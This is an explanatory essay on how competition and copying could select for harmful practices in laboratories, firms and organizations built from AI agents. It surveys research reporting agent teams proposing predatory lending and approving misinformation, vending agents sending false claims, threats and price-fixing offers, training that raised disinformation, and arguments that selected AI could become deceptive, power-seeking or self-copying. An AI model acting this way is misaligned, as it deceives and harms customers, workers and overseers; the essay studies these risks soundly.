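A laboratory that cuts its effort from 75 to 15 publishes two and a half times as much. Because it works faster, it makes slightly more true discoveries, about six instead of five. But it also reports about 14 false ones instead of three, and readers can't tell which are which.

After each round, the simulation picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten again, and the one with the most credit for its publications founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with small random changes. All laboratories started with an effort of 75, but over a million rounds average effort fell sharply and false discoveries became common. Methods spread only because the laboratories that used them founded more new laboratories, so this is a pure case of selection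 between organizations.

Checking one another's results slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were repeats. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories earned half the usual credit for repeating a published study. If the original result failed the check, the laboratory that had published it lost 100 times what the paper had earned. When half of all studies were repeats, careful laboratories could earn more on average than careless ones, but a few careless ones escaped detection by luck and earned the most. Only the most successful of ten laboratories founded each new one, so the spread of careless methods depended more on these few than on average earnings.

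In real science, the pressure to publish has grown. In one field of biology, researchers hired by France's national research center had an average of 22 publications in 2013, up from 12.5 in 2005. Smaldino and McElreath also gathered 44 reviews of research in the social and behavioral sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period despite repeated warnings. The figures suggest that something rewards weak studies, but they don't fully match the model, which predicts that quality will decline. The quality of real studies stayed low without declining. Researchers who knowingly cut corners could produce the same figures.

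Selection for publications need not ruin research. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) modeled laboratories that could spend effort on theory, which helps them pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. They found that this can promote good science despite the pressure to publish. Smaldino and McElreath's equations suggest that this is partly because carelessness increases output less when more hypotheses are true. If half of all new hypotheses are true, a laboratory with an effort of 15 publishes only 1.4 times as much as one with an effort of 75.

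### Workers who can leave, and rules for every rival

Companies compete for workers as well as for customers. If workers can move to a safer factory, a dangerous one has to pay more or lose them. Suppose safety equipment costs $1,000 a year per worker, and workers would give up $2,000 a year in pay to have it. If a safer factory nearby pays the same wage, the dangerous one has to pay $2,000 more to keep its staff, so buying the equipment is cheaper. If the dangerous factory is the only employer in town, it can save the $1,000 and lose hardly anyone.

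Workers also have to know about the danger. A nurse knows what two hospitals pay but may not know which one has more accidents. Most of the Oregon researchers had expected safe companies to last longer because they would attract and keep better workers. If the Oregon companies with more injuries did have lower costs, the advantage of better workers was usually too small to cover the cost of safety.

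Customers can also make harmful practices less profitable. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) model what happens when some consumers boycott firms that pollute or use child labor. Shleifer thinks protests can change how a company like Nike behaves, because its famous brand earns it extra profit, but not how a subcontractor that barely breaks even behaves. He writes that most people want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them.

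A law can stop all competitors at once from gaining an advantage by harming their workers. Needles with built-in shields protect hospital workers from infections such as HIV and hepatitis, but they cost more than ordinary needles. The Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act of 2000 required American employers to use safer devices, so hospitals could no longer save money by buying ordinary needles.

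But safety law can also leave less safe companies with much of their advantage. Oregon's rules are at least as strict as the national ones, yet companies with serious injuries still tended to outlast the others. According to Fisher College of Business, policy should make injuries more expensive for employers or reward companies that avoid them.

Shleifer doubts that regulation can do much against competition, especially where the state is weak. The shoe factory saves $100,000 a year by hiring children. If inspectors catch it only one year in ten, the fine has to exceed $1 million to make hiring them unprofitable, and a factory that size could never pay it. The law also doesn't reach factories in other countries, which can keep hiring children and selling cheaper shoes.

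When fines don't work, a government can change what companies compete for. Chile can already take away a testing firm's license, and Barahona and colleagues doubt that any harsher penalty would be credible. They recommend giving each local market to a single firm, as Ireland, Portugal and Spain do. Firms would still compete on price for the contract, but the winner would have no reason to please drivers by passing dirty cars. Drivers might wait longer, since competition shortened inspections by 26 percent, though part of that reduction may have come from less careful checks.

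## How selection would act on organizations built from AI agents

The simulated laboratories that filled journals with false results passed on their methods almost unchanged to the laboratories they founded. Real companies seldom manage this, because a company that opens a branch in another city has to hire strangers, who bring their own habits. But anyone who has an AI agent's files can copy it exactly, so a company made up mostly of AI agents could found offshoots that work just as it does.

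### Copying a whole company

The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, who can't be copied. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes this argument and imagines companies whose AI workers can be copied. Such a company could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together. Copies of one AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. A successful company could also be the template for a hundred others in different industries. Patel is only 25 percent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

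A simple version already exists. Paperclip, a program for managing teams of AI agents, can save a company as a folder of text files. According to Paperclip's *Export & Import*, the folder holds the company's goal, each agent's role and instructions, and who reports to whom. Another user can load the folder as a new company with a new name. Paperclip also offers a catalog of ready-made companies.

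The folder leaves out passwords, and the copied agents don't start regular work until someone switches them on. The copy also has no customers, reputation or money, which may be what made the original successful. The software makes inheritance easy, but it doesn't ensure that the copy will succeed.

### Faithful copies and fast turnover

The earlier model can show how much faithful copying matters. Suppose a harmful trait makes organizations 10 percent more successful in each round, and half of all organizations start with it. Suppose also that after each round, copying errors cause a certain proportion of the organizations with the trait to lose it, and the same proportion of those without it to gain it. The table gives the share of organizations with the trait after ten years.

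| Copying errors | A round takes five years | A round takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| One in five | 52.3% | 53.5% |
| One in 100 | 54.6% | 90.1% |

When turnover is faster and copying is faithful, the trait spreads from half of the organizations to nine in ten. If copying is poor, errors soon undo each round's gains. If there are only two rounds in ten years, the trait spreads little even with faithful copying.

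The calculation assumes that the trait gives its full advantage in every round, however short, which is doubtful for many businesses. An AI company might copy itself in minutes, but it could take a year of sales to show which of two companies is more profitable. If the advantage builds up at the same rate per year as before, shorter rounds each provide less of it, and the yearly total stays the same. A month may be long enough to judge a company that trades shares, but not one that builds houses. Patel likewise expects profits and losses to remain a slower check on companies' internal planning.

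### Many companies, few models

Selection also depends on differences between organizations, and copying reduces them. A 10 percent advantage raises a trait's share by 2.4 percentage points in a round when half of all organizations have it, but by less than 0.2 points when 98 percent do.

AI companies might be very similar from the start. Suppose a thousand of them run on just three models, and one model is more willing than the others to mislead customers. For this trait there are effectively only three competitors, so chance matters more. Competition among companies that use the same model can't change how common the trait is. But if a developer retrains its model, hundreds of companies may change overnight, for reasons unrelated to how well they were doing.

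The companies would still differ in their goals, instructions and lines of reporting, and selection could act on those differences. Selection would have less to act on if the companies merged. Patel expects AI to make coordination so easy that firms become much larger, though not necessarily so large that one takes over the economy. With only a few giant firms, a harmful practice could last a long time without giving the firm that uses it any advantage, much as Hanson fears that bad customs can last in a world with few cultures.

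### Minds that accept deletion

Copying could also change what an organization does to the minds that work in it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate particular human brains well enough to do people's jobs. He argues that competition would favor superorganisms, his term for groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

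The main advantage of organizations built from AI agents is that they can delete members freely. Suppose an emulation produces 100 units of work an hour when fresh, but averages 40 over a day because it gets tired, bored or distracted. A company could save the emulation when it is freshest, run a copy for an hour, delete it and start another. The company would get two and a half times as much work from the same computers, but it would delete a copy every hour. It could also train a million copies by different methods and delete all but the best. Deleting copies before their experiences change them would keep the whole workforce loyal.

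Emulations that cared about their own survival would object to this, but Shulman thinks they would lose out. Companies would keep making copies until wages barely covered the cost of running them. A line of emulations with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for computers. A country could forbid the practice, but if economies doubled in size every few weeks, a country that allowed it might soon dominate the rest. Such a country might also be more ready for war, because a superorganism could lose 90 percent of its members and quickly replace them.

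Shulman makes an exception for a worldwide authority strong enough to control the competition. He thinks superorganisms might make such an authority easier to create. Rival states could inspect each other with joint teams of copies and regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier version so they couldn't carry secrets home.

Whether deletion harms a copy depends on what matters in survival. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who holds such a view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. But if competition favors minds that accept deletion, their acceptance is poor evidence that deletion does them no harm. In the earlier model, deletion has a large direct advantage, and losing a copy produces almost no feedback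 because another copy replaces it at once.

Today's AI agents are not copies of human brains, and it is uncertain whether anything can be good or bad for them. But a workforce of loyal copies would also affect the people who remain in an organization. Members' resistance can hold back a harmful trait, as in the earlier model. Some of that resistance comes from clerks who ignore a cruel rule or supervisors who refuse to enforce it. If obedient agents take over those jobs, resistance weakens and the trait spreads further. Patel sees an advantage in AI employees pursuing only the company's profit. He expects conflict between AI managers who know everything about the company and shareholders who know almost nothing.

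### When separate beings become parts of one

In a transition in individuality, independent living things become parts of a larger one that reproduces as a whole, as when single cells became bodies. Animal and plant cells descend from an earlier partnership between two kinds of microbe. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. In every known transition, the parts lost much of their independence.

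The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, asks whether something a species itself produces could become part of such a union. He notes that living things have produced new lineages, though hostile ones, such as the cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils that pass from animal to animal and have evolved as lineages of their own. He then describes three routes by which humans and AI might form a new kind of individual, and what each would require.

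AI could change human evolution without reproducing. Long-lived systems that manage communication and decisions could affect who prospers and has children, even as their developers keep updating them. This requires only that the systems last and that people depend on them. But the combination of human and AI would have no offspring of its own, so Rainey thinks this falls short of a transition. It would come closer if institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system.

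AI systems could also form their own lineages by copying themselves and passing on their differences. They might then enter partnerships with people, similar to the one between the two microbes. For such a partnership to become a transition, people and AI would have to become reliably tied together, so that each did better when the other did. They would probably also need ways to punish or abandon partners that exploited them.

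Children might instead inherit AI from their parents. Rainey imagines a society that gives each child a system derived from the ones the parents used. This would require a reliable rule of inheritance but no change in human genes. Families together with their AI would then vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so selection could act on the combination. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a transition, and notes that parents already pass on devices and accounts. Selection would be slow, though, with only four rounds per century if a generation lasts 25 years.

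Rainey sets out conditions for a transition but does not predict one, and he calls the analysis of humans and AI speculative. He and the ecologist Michael Hochberg had already suggested that people might become components of a larger whole coordinated by AI. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they find it hard to predict whether such a change would be adaptive. Even an adaptive change could cause people to lose control over their lives, because "adaptive" here refers to the success of the whole.

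### Companies as the vehicle

Companies could go through many more rounds of selection in a century than families could. Rainey points out that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If AI systems held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, someone could copy those systems to a new place, where they would recruit new people. Rainey thanks Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna for ideas about how businesses might be suited to this.

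Schönfeldt argues in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that such companies could carry humans and AI through a transition without anyone intending it. Ordinary companies rarely reproduce because training people and transferring a structure are expensive. AI agents could make both cheap. A transition would require that people and agents be bound to each other, that their companies descend from other companies, and that closer dependence improve their success. The analysis is theoretical, and Schönfeldt describes the results as preliminary.

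Copying could plausibly give companies parents and offspring, but it is less clear that it would bind people to them. A mitochondrion can't choose to leave its cell, and it descends from the mitochondria of the parent cell. People in a new company would be more like the Dutch East India Company's sailors. The company would inherit the jobs that people do, but it would hire people from outside to fill them, and their children would grow up outside it too.

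Recruits have the advantage that they may be able to leave. But a company can replace the employees it wears out, whereas a cell can't do without its mitochondria. Rainey expects such companies to hire and keep people to the extent that they comply with routines that AI controls. This would happen even without a complete transition if obedient staff helped a company found more offshoots.

### Selfish machines or domesticated ones

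The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would also change the AI agents themselves. AI systems differ, new ones resemble older ones, and some spread more than others, so they meet the conditions for natural selection. Companies and governments that want to beat their rivals will adopt the most effective agents and let them make more and more decisions. Hendrycks expects these agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly constrained by moral rules. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and he thinks the special conditions that produce helpful ones are unlikely to hold between people and advanced AI.

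In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dogs meet the same conditions, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because people decided which dogs would breed. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI is still domesticated by that standard, since people choose which systems to develop and release. Developers also have reason to reject systems that show signs of selfishness.

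Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich also accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI that "goes feral", meaning it copies itself without human supervision. If such systems competed for computing power and money over many generations, selfish ones would probably win.

A clever agent might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that the agent would already have to be selfish to want to hide it. For natural selection to explain the selfishness, the trait would have to grow a little in each generation without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair objection to the claim that selection alone would create scheming machines. But Darwin wrote, in a passage Boudry and Friederich quote, that breeders can select only for what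 they can observe. If developers release every agent that behaves well in tests, they will also release agents that behave badly elsewhere.

Boudry and Friederich then ask whether market competition could undo domestication. They point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed. Passengers want safe flights, and regulators investigate crashes. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's poor security came to light, leading to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and its developers understand it less well than engineers understand reactors.

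### Who breeds the companies?

The comparison with domestication is weaker for companies than for agents, because nobody chooses which kinds of company become common. *Businesses run by agents, governed by humans* describes Paperclip, its publisher's product, as a way to give agents budgets, goals and oversight. Each business run this way has someone who can choose its agents with care.

Suppose 100 owners each choose an agent to manage their staff. Ninety choose a considerate one, and ten choose a harsh one that makes their companies 10 percent more successful per round. If the companies grow in proportion to their success, the harsh managers' share of all business rises from 10 percent to 22 percent after ten rounds and to about 90 percent after 46, even though every owner chose deliberately and none changed agents. A considerate owner could foresee this result and still be unable to prevent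 it, like a shoe factory owner who refuses to hire children.

The airline example turned out well because the people who choose an airline are also the ones who die if it crashes. In Chile, drivers chose lenient testing stations, and other people breathed the dirty air. Both cases fit Boudry and Friederich's view that safety depends on consumers' preferences, regulation and liability. Their reply therefore shows only that competition need not produce dangerous AI. It leaves open how often the people with the power to choose will reward companies that treat their members well.

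The dispute is also about whether agents will become selfish, but a company can harm people without selfish agents. A perfectly tame agent would enforce a brutal work schedule and wouldn't complain, make exceptions or alert a newspaper. Successful domestication would remove the danger that worries Hendrycks, but it would also help owners impose harmful rules.

### Rules that have to pay for themselves

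Rules inside and around companies could change which behavior succeeds. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, develops this idea with a version of the Price equation that has separate terms for selection among an organization's humans, selection among its AI agents, and the effects of each on the other. He combines it with the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. She found that members of lasting communities tend to monitor one another, help make the rules, and punish repeated offenses more severely than first ones.

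Harré illustrates the last of these with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets one year in jail. If both cheat, each gets two. If only one cheats, the cheat goes free and the other gets three years. Cheating therefore saves a player a year whatever the other does. If a rule adds 0.4 years for every earlier offense, a player with two earlier offenses still gains by cheating, because the penalty is 0.8 years. After three offenses the penalty is 1.2 years, and the player no longer gains by cheating. An AI agent that plans ahead might stop sooner to avoid building up a record.

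A company has to want such a rule, however, and in Harré's framework rules compete as well. The success of a rule, V, is

V = αH + βA + γC − c

where H is the average payoff to the humans in the organization, A is the average payoff to its AI agents, C measures how far the two rise and fall together, and c is the cost of running the rule. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each of these contributes to the organization's success. Rules with an above-average V become more common.

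Suppose a rule that guarantees rest breaks raises H by 2, leaves A and C unchanged and costs 1. It increases V if α is above 0.5. Much like feedback strength in the earlier model, α measures how much the organization gains when its people do well. If AI agents take over most of the work and α falls to 0.2, the rule brings in 0.4 and still costs 1, so companies that drop it will do better and protective rules like it would disappear. Harré is more hopeful because he expects the best results from companies in which humans and AI make each other more productive. Where that is true, competition can favor rules that protect people.

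One of Harré's cases shows how well feedback from workers can work. Amazon's scheduling software gave some workers consecutive shifts with less than eight hours between them, which company policy allowed. Absences and safety incidents increased, workers protested, and the company eventually abandoned the system. Harré interprets this as selection against a bad rule, but it could equally be a management decision, since only one company dropped one program. Either way, the absences hurt Amazon because it needed those workers to turn up.

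His other case is trading firms, which use automatic limits to stop their algorithms when the risk gets too high. A firm has its own reason to adopt such limits, because a runaway algorithm can lose the firm's money. Exchanges and regulators also impose limits on all traders. Harré recommends similar outside pressure on employers, including stronger bargaining rights for workers and taxes that don't favor machines over people. A rule that binds every competitor can last even where α is low, as long as the government that enforces it still has a reason to protect workers.

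## Experiments on groups of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test parts of this theory by putting AI agents into teams, markets and simulated societies. Each agent runs on a language model, which produces text and computer code, and gets its role from written instructions called a prompt.

### Teams that propose what one agent refuses

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, a regional bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. According to a blog post by Shen and colleagues, a single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 objected that the most profitable plan would be predatory lending and suggested programs to improve customers' finances instead. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling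 them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing.

The study covered 12 tasks. Ten took place in a simulated consultancy, where agents working as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these ten on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. The other two tasks went to a software team with a project manager and several programmers. In one, the team had to write a program that recommends news articles, using data in which false stories drew more views. In the other, it had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

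For the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished programs. The business score came from article views or the cost per patient, and the ethics score from the share of false articles or missed sepsis cases. For the consultancy, another AI model graded the proposals on six business criteria, such as innovation and cost savings, and eight ethics criteria adapted from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. All scores ran from 0 to 1. On the bank task, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. Across the 12 tasks, teams on average did better at business and worse at ethics than single agents.

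Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But when the researchers left out refusals, the ethics gap shrank only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. People who rated 74 of the proposals also scored single agents higher, at 0.72 against 0.38 for teams.

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why. Dividing up the work seems to have been one cause. An agent assigned only to search the web or project revenues seldom considered whether the whole plan was ethical, and managers did not write ethical limits into the smaller jobs. Teams also failed to act on objections. Agents that were focused on their own jobs ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. In the software team, one agent asked another to approve a strategy that maximized misinformation,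 and the second agent did so even though it had developed a more balanced method itself. In the earlier model, members' resistance can hold back a harmful trait, but the objectors in these teams had no power to block anything, and adding reviewers did not close the gap.

The result depends heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams fell from 0.48 to about 0.05 in the consultancy and almost vanished in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to format their emails correctly. The consultancy's structure, however, made little difference across the 90 arrangements the researchers tried.

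By the study's estimates, the Opus 4.5 consultancy teams scored about 0.50 higher on ethics than the Opus 4.1 teams but about 0.58 lower on business. Clients who looked only at the business score would therefore hire the less ethical Opus 4.1 team. However, that score leaves out legal penalties. Countrywide Financial, the lender whose case inspired the bank task, had to pay $335 million.

Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, an informal simulation, produced a similar failure without any obvious temptation. Five agents with different jobs handled a service outage at a medical client. Each described the cause in terms of its own job, and the company's records wrongly showed that the client was owed no credit. The agents did not correct the records even after all five had received decisive evidence. A single agent in the same scenario did not make this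 mistake. The effect was hard to produce, and it did not appear when the agents shared one document or when the test was obviously about lying.

### Conformity and the size of the group

Agents can also give up a preference because others around them have a different one. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They formed groups of 50 agents running on the same model, then repeatedly picked one agent, told it what the others thought and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and earned nothing for agreeing.

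Let m be the share of the group that supports the first opinion minus the share that supports the second, so that m runs from −1 to 1. The chance that an agent chooses the first opinion closely followed

P = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own preference.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. If the group is evenly divided, an agent chooses the first opinion 60 percent of the time, so the group tends to settle on it. But if 48 of the 50 agents support the second opinion, an agent chooses the first only about 4 percent of the time, and the group stays where it is. If the preference is stronger, with h = 0.4, that chance rises to 11 percent, which is enough to start moving the group back toward the first opinion.

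De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it is stuck on the opinion it would have rejected had it started evenly split, whether or not that opinion is bad for anyone. By their calculations, this could happen for about 60 percent of the pairs with Google's Gemini and 30 percent with ChatGPT. Trials that started groups on the disfavored side matched the calculations well. In one test, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The group changed its opinion and did not change back after those agents were removed. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

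Groups of AI agents could differ in ways that selection can act on. Two companies that use the same model might keep different habits because they started differently, much as human groups stay different when newcomers copy the majority.

However, large groups may turn out alike if they start without any history. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain 100 points if they pick the same word and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds. The researchers tested four models on eleven word pairs. To simulate very large groups, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew choices from those probabilities.

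Single agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o had no preference between "White" and "African". Groups of three that reached agreement settled on "African" 60 percent of the time, groups of ten 72 percent, groups of 100 98 percent and groups of 1,000 every time. Single agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more reversed that preference. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

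Flint and colleagues say that this kind of bias does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values. The bias matters here because it affects how much organizations differ. If many three-agent companies played the game, about 40 percent would end up with the less common word. With 1,000 agents in each company, none would, so selection would have no difference to act on.

### Training models to win customers and votes

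None of these groups had to beat a rival. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) added competition by training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and another AI model played 20 people who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

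After the second kind of training, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model in about 56 percent of comparisons. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent. Qwen's social media posts won about 57.5 percent of comparisons, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. El and Zou report this last change as a rise of 188.6 percent, which is correct but makes a small share sound large. Their summary also pairs some gains from one model or training method with harms from another.

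Harm increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent even though the posts became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches also fit poorly with the claim that deception helped the models win, because misrepresentation rose by 40 to 57 percent, depending on the method, but the pitches became hardly any more successful. El and Zou did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen messages, which would have shown how much of the harm came from competition and how much from training itself.

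The gains probably don't depend on the simulated audience. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

The procedure resembles selection because winning messages shape the next version of the model and losing messages do not. As with Muir's hens, the outcome depends on what the selector rewards, and the audience rewarded persuasion without checking the facts. But in each case a single model changed, and no company closed because its honest model lost customers.

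### Vending machines, a café and a shop

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the startup Andon Labs, agents manage rival vending machine businesses for a year. Each business starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and closes if it misses ten payments in a row. The agents set prices, buy stock and email one another. Their instructions tell them to make a profit but neither allow nor forbid deception.

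Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analyzed 2,583 emails from 20 of these simulated years, which included 13 models. They classified 12.6 percent as misaligned because they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. False claims were the most common problem, and the researchers could check many of them against the simulation's records. In one email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that a competitor charge $2.50 for standard items, a price the others were considering, to protect everyone's profits.

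Agents sent more such emails when their stock was low and after receiving one from a competitor. Agents that had received one had 1.65 times the odds of sending one, which is like going from a 10 percent chance to about 15.5 percent. More capable models were not more likely to send them. These are correlations, but they suggest that pressure and rivals' conduct matter, as Shleifer's shoe factory example would predict. The businesses could fail, but new ones did not inherit the methods of successful rivals.

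Andon Labs has also opened real businesses with human staff. In April 2026 it put Mona, an agent that runs on Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. Mona hired people, obtained permits and gave the baristas instructions through a messaging app. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs hoped that setup costs explained much of the loss.

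*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, an agent at the company's shop in San Francisco, wrote an attendance policy, forgot it, and later dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. A human manager might well have dismissed the same person, so this is weak evidence of mistreatment. In September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026). Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to promote Andon Labs. If that is its purpose, the shop could stay open without making a profit. Neither business has yet shown a commercial advantage that would help its way of managing people spread.

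### Agents that inherit strategies

A few experiments include inheritance. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), an early example, used a game in which agents can give resources to one another. After each generation, the poorer half dropped out, and new agents wrote strategies after seeing those of the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those on GPT-4o. Selection might not explain these changes, because a model may tend to write strategies that are more generous, or less, than the ones it was shown.

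In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users of AI assistants. Each user chose one of three models and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The model wrote a strategy and turned it into a computer program, which played 20-round games in randomly formed groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared earnings with another user and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if that user had earned more. The table gives average results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 percent at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100 percent at the highest.

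| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Sharing a natural resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Users copied whoever earned more, and in large groups nearly everyone ended up poorer. Willis and colleagues think that selection between groups probably helped cooperation survive in groups of four in two of the games. Small random groups differ more from one another than large ones do, and some consist entirely of cooperative agents. If half of all users are cooperative, about one in 16 groups of four will be entirely cooperative, but practically no groups of 64 will be.

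This can't be the whole explanation for the public goods game. The game doubles each contribution and divides the result equally, so in a group of four, a player who contributes one unit gets back only half a unit. Players who always contributed would do worse than players who never did. The cooperative programs probably survived because many contributed only if enough others had done so in the previous round, so a selfish player soon stopped benefiting from their contributions. Users inherited strategies, but each group lasted for only one game and produced no new groups.

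*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of selection. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their prompts, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, mistakes were free, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable agents. The researchers never told the agents how the market worked.

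Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the market where mistakes were expensive, but fell from 37 to 10 percent in the market where generating text was expensive. The second market did not reward wrong answers, but agents that wrote out their calculations spent more and went bankrupt sooner. Prompts in this market came to include phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". At first, the average agent there used 309 tokens and lost 209 units a round, which would bankrupt it in five rounds. By the end, it used 160 tokens and lost 60 units a round, so it could last 17 rounds.

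Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed two agents at random each round, regardless of success. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent in this version, a change that could be due to chance. Selection, rather than the rewording of prompts alone, therefore made the agents careless. In Smaldino and McElreath's model of laboratories, careless methods also spread under selection because they saved time.

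In the earlier model's terms, feedback was strong in the first market, because wrong answers hurt the agent that gave them, and absent in the second. Real customers would often notice if nine answers in ten were wrong, and the agents giving those answers would then lose out to competitors. But customers might not notice bad legal or medical advice for years.

The experiment also bears on Boudry and Friederich's argument that developers can keep AI domesticated by rejecting selfish systems. None of these agents was selfish or even had information that it was competing. The researchers controlled which agents reproduced, but their selection rule made the agents less useful. Anyone who had checked the answers could have changed the rule.

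### Competition, inheritance and teams

Each of the main experiments lacks competition, inheritance or lasting teams of agents, so none is a full test of selection between organizations.

| Study | Competition | Inheritance | Lasting teams of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| De Marzo and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Flint and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| El and Zou | Yes | Through training | No |
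| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | No, one agent per business |
| Willis and colleagues | Yes | Through copying | No, new groups for each game |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Yes | Through prompts | No |

The first three studies test whether a group of agents behaves like its members. It often doesn't, so a company can't rely on tests of single agents to predict what a team will do. The other studies test whether competition makes harmful behavior more common, and the most controlled evidence comes from agents doing arithmetic. The harm in these studies falls mostly on customers, borrowers or other players. Only the café and the shop had human employees, and two unprofitable businesses can't show whether competition favors treating employees badly.

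A fuller test would combine these designs. Consultancies like those of Shen and colleagues could compete for clients. Researchers could replace failed teams with altered copies of successful ones, copying their roles and their rules about who emails whom. They could vary how much a team loses when its advice harms a client's employees, and compare the results with a version that replaces teams at random. If the theory is right, teams that ignore objections should spread when that loss is small and die out when it is large.

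## What happens to people whom firms and states no longer need

In an experiment, researchers can decide how much a team of AI agents loses when its advice harms people. For real firms and states, that loss depends on how much they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over what these people do, an organization may lose little by harming them.

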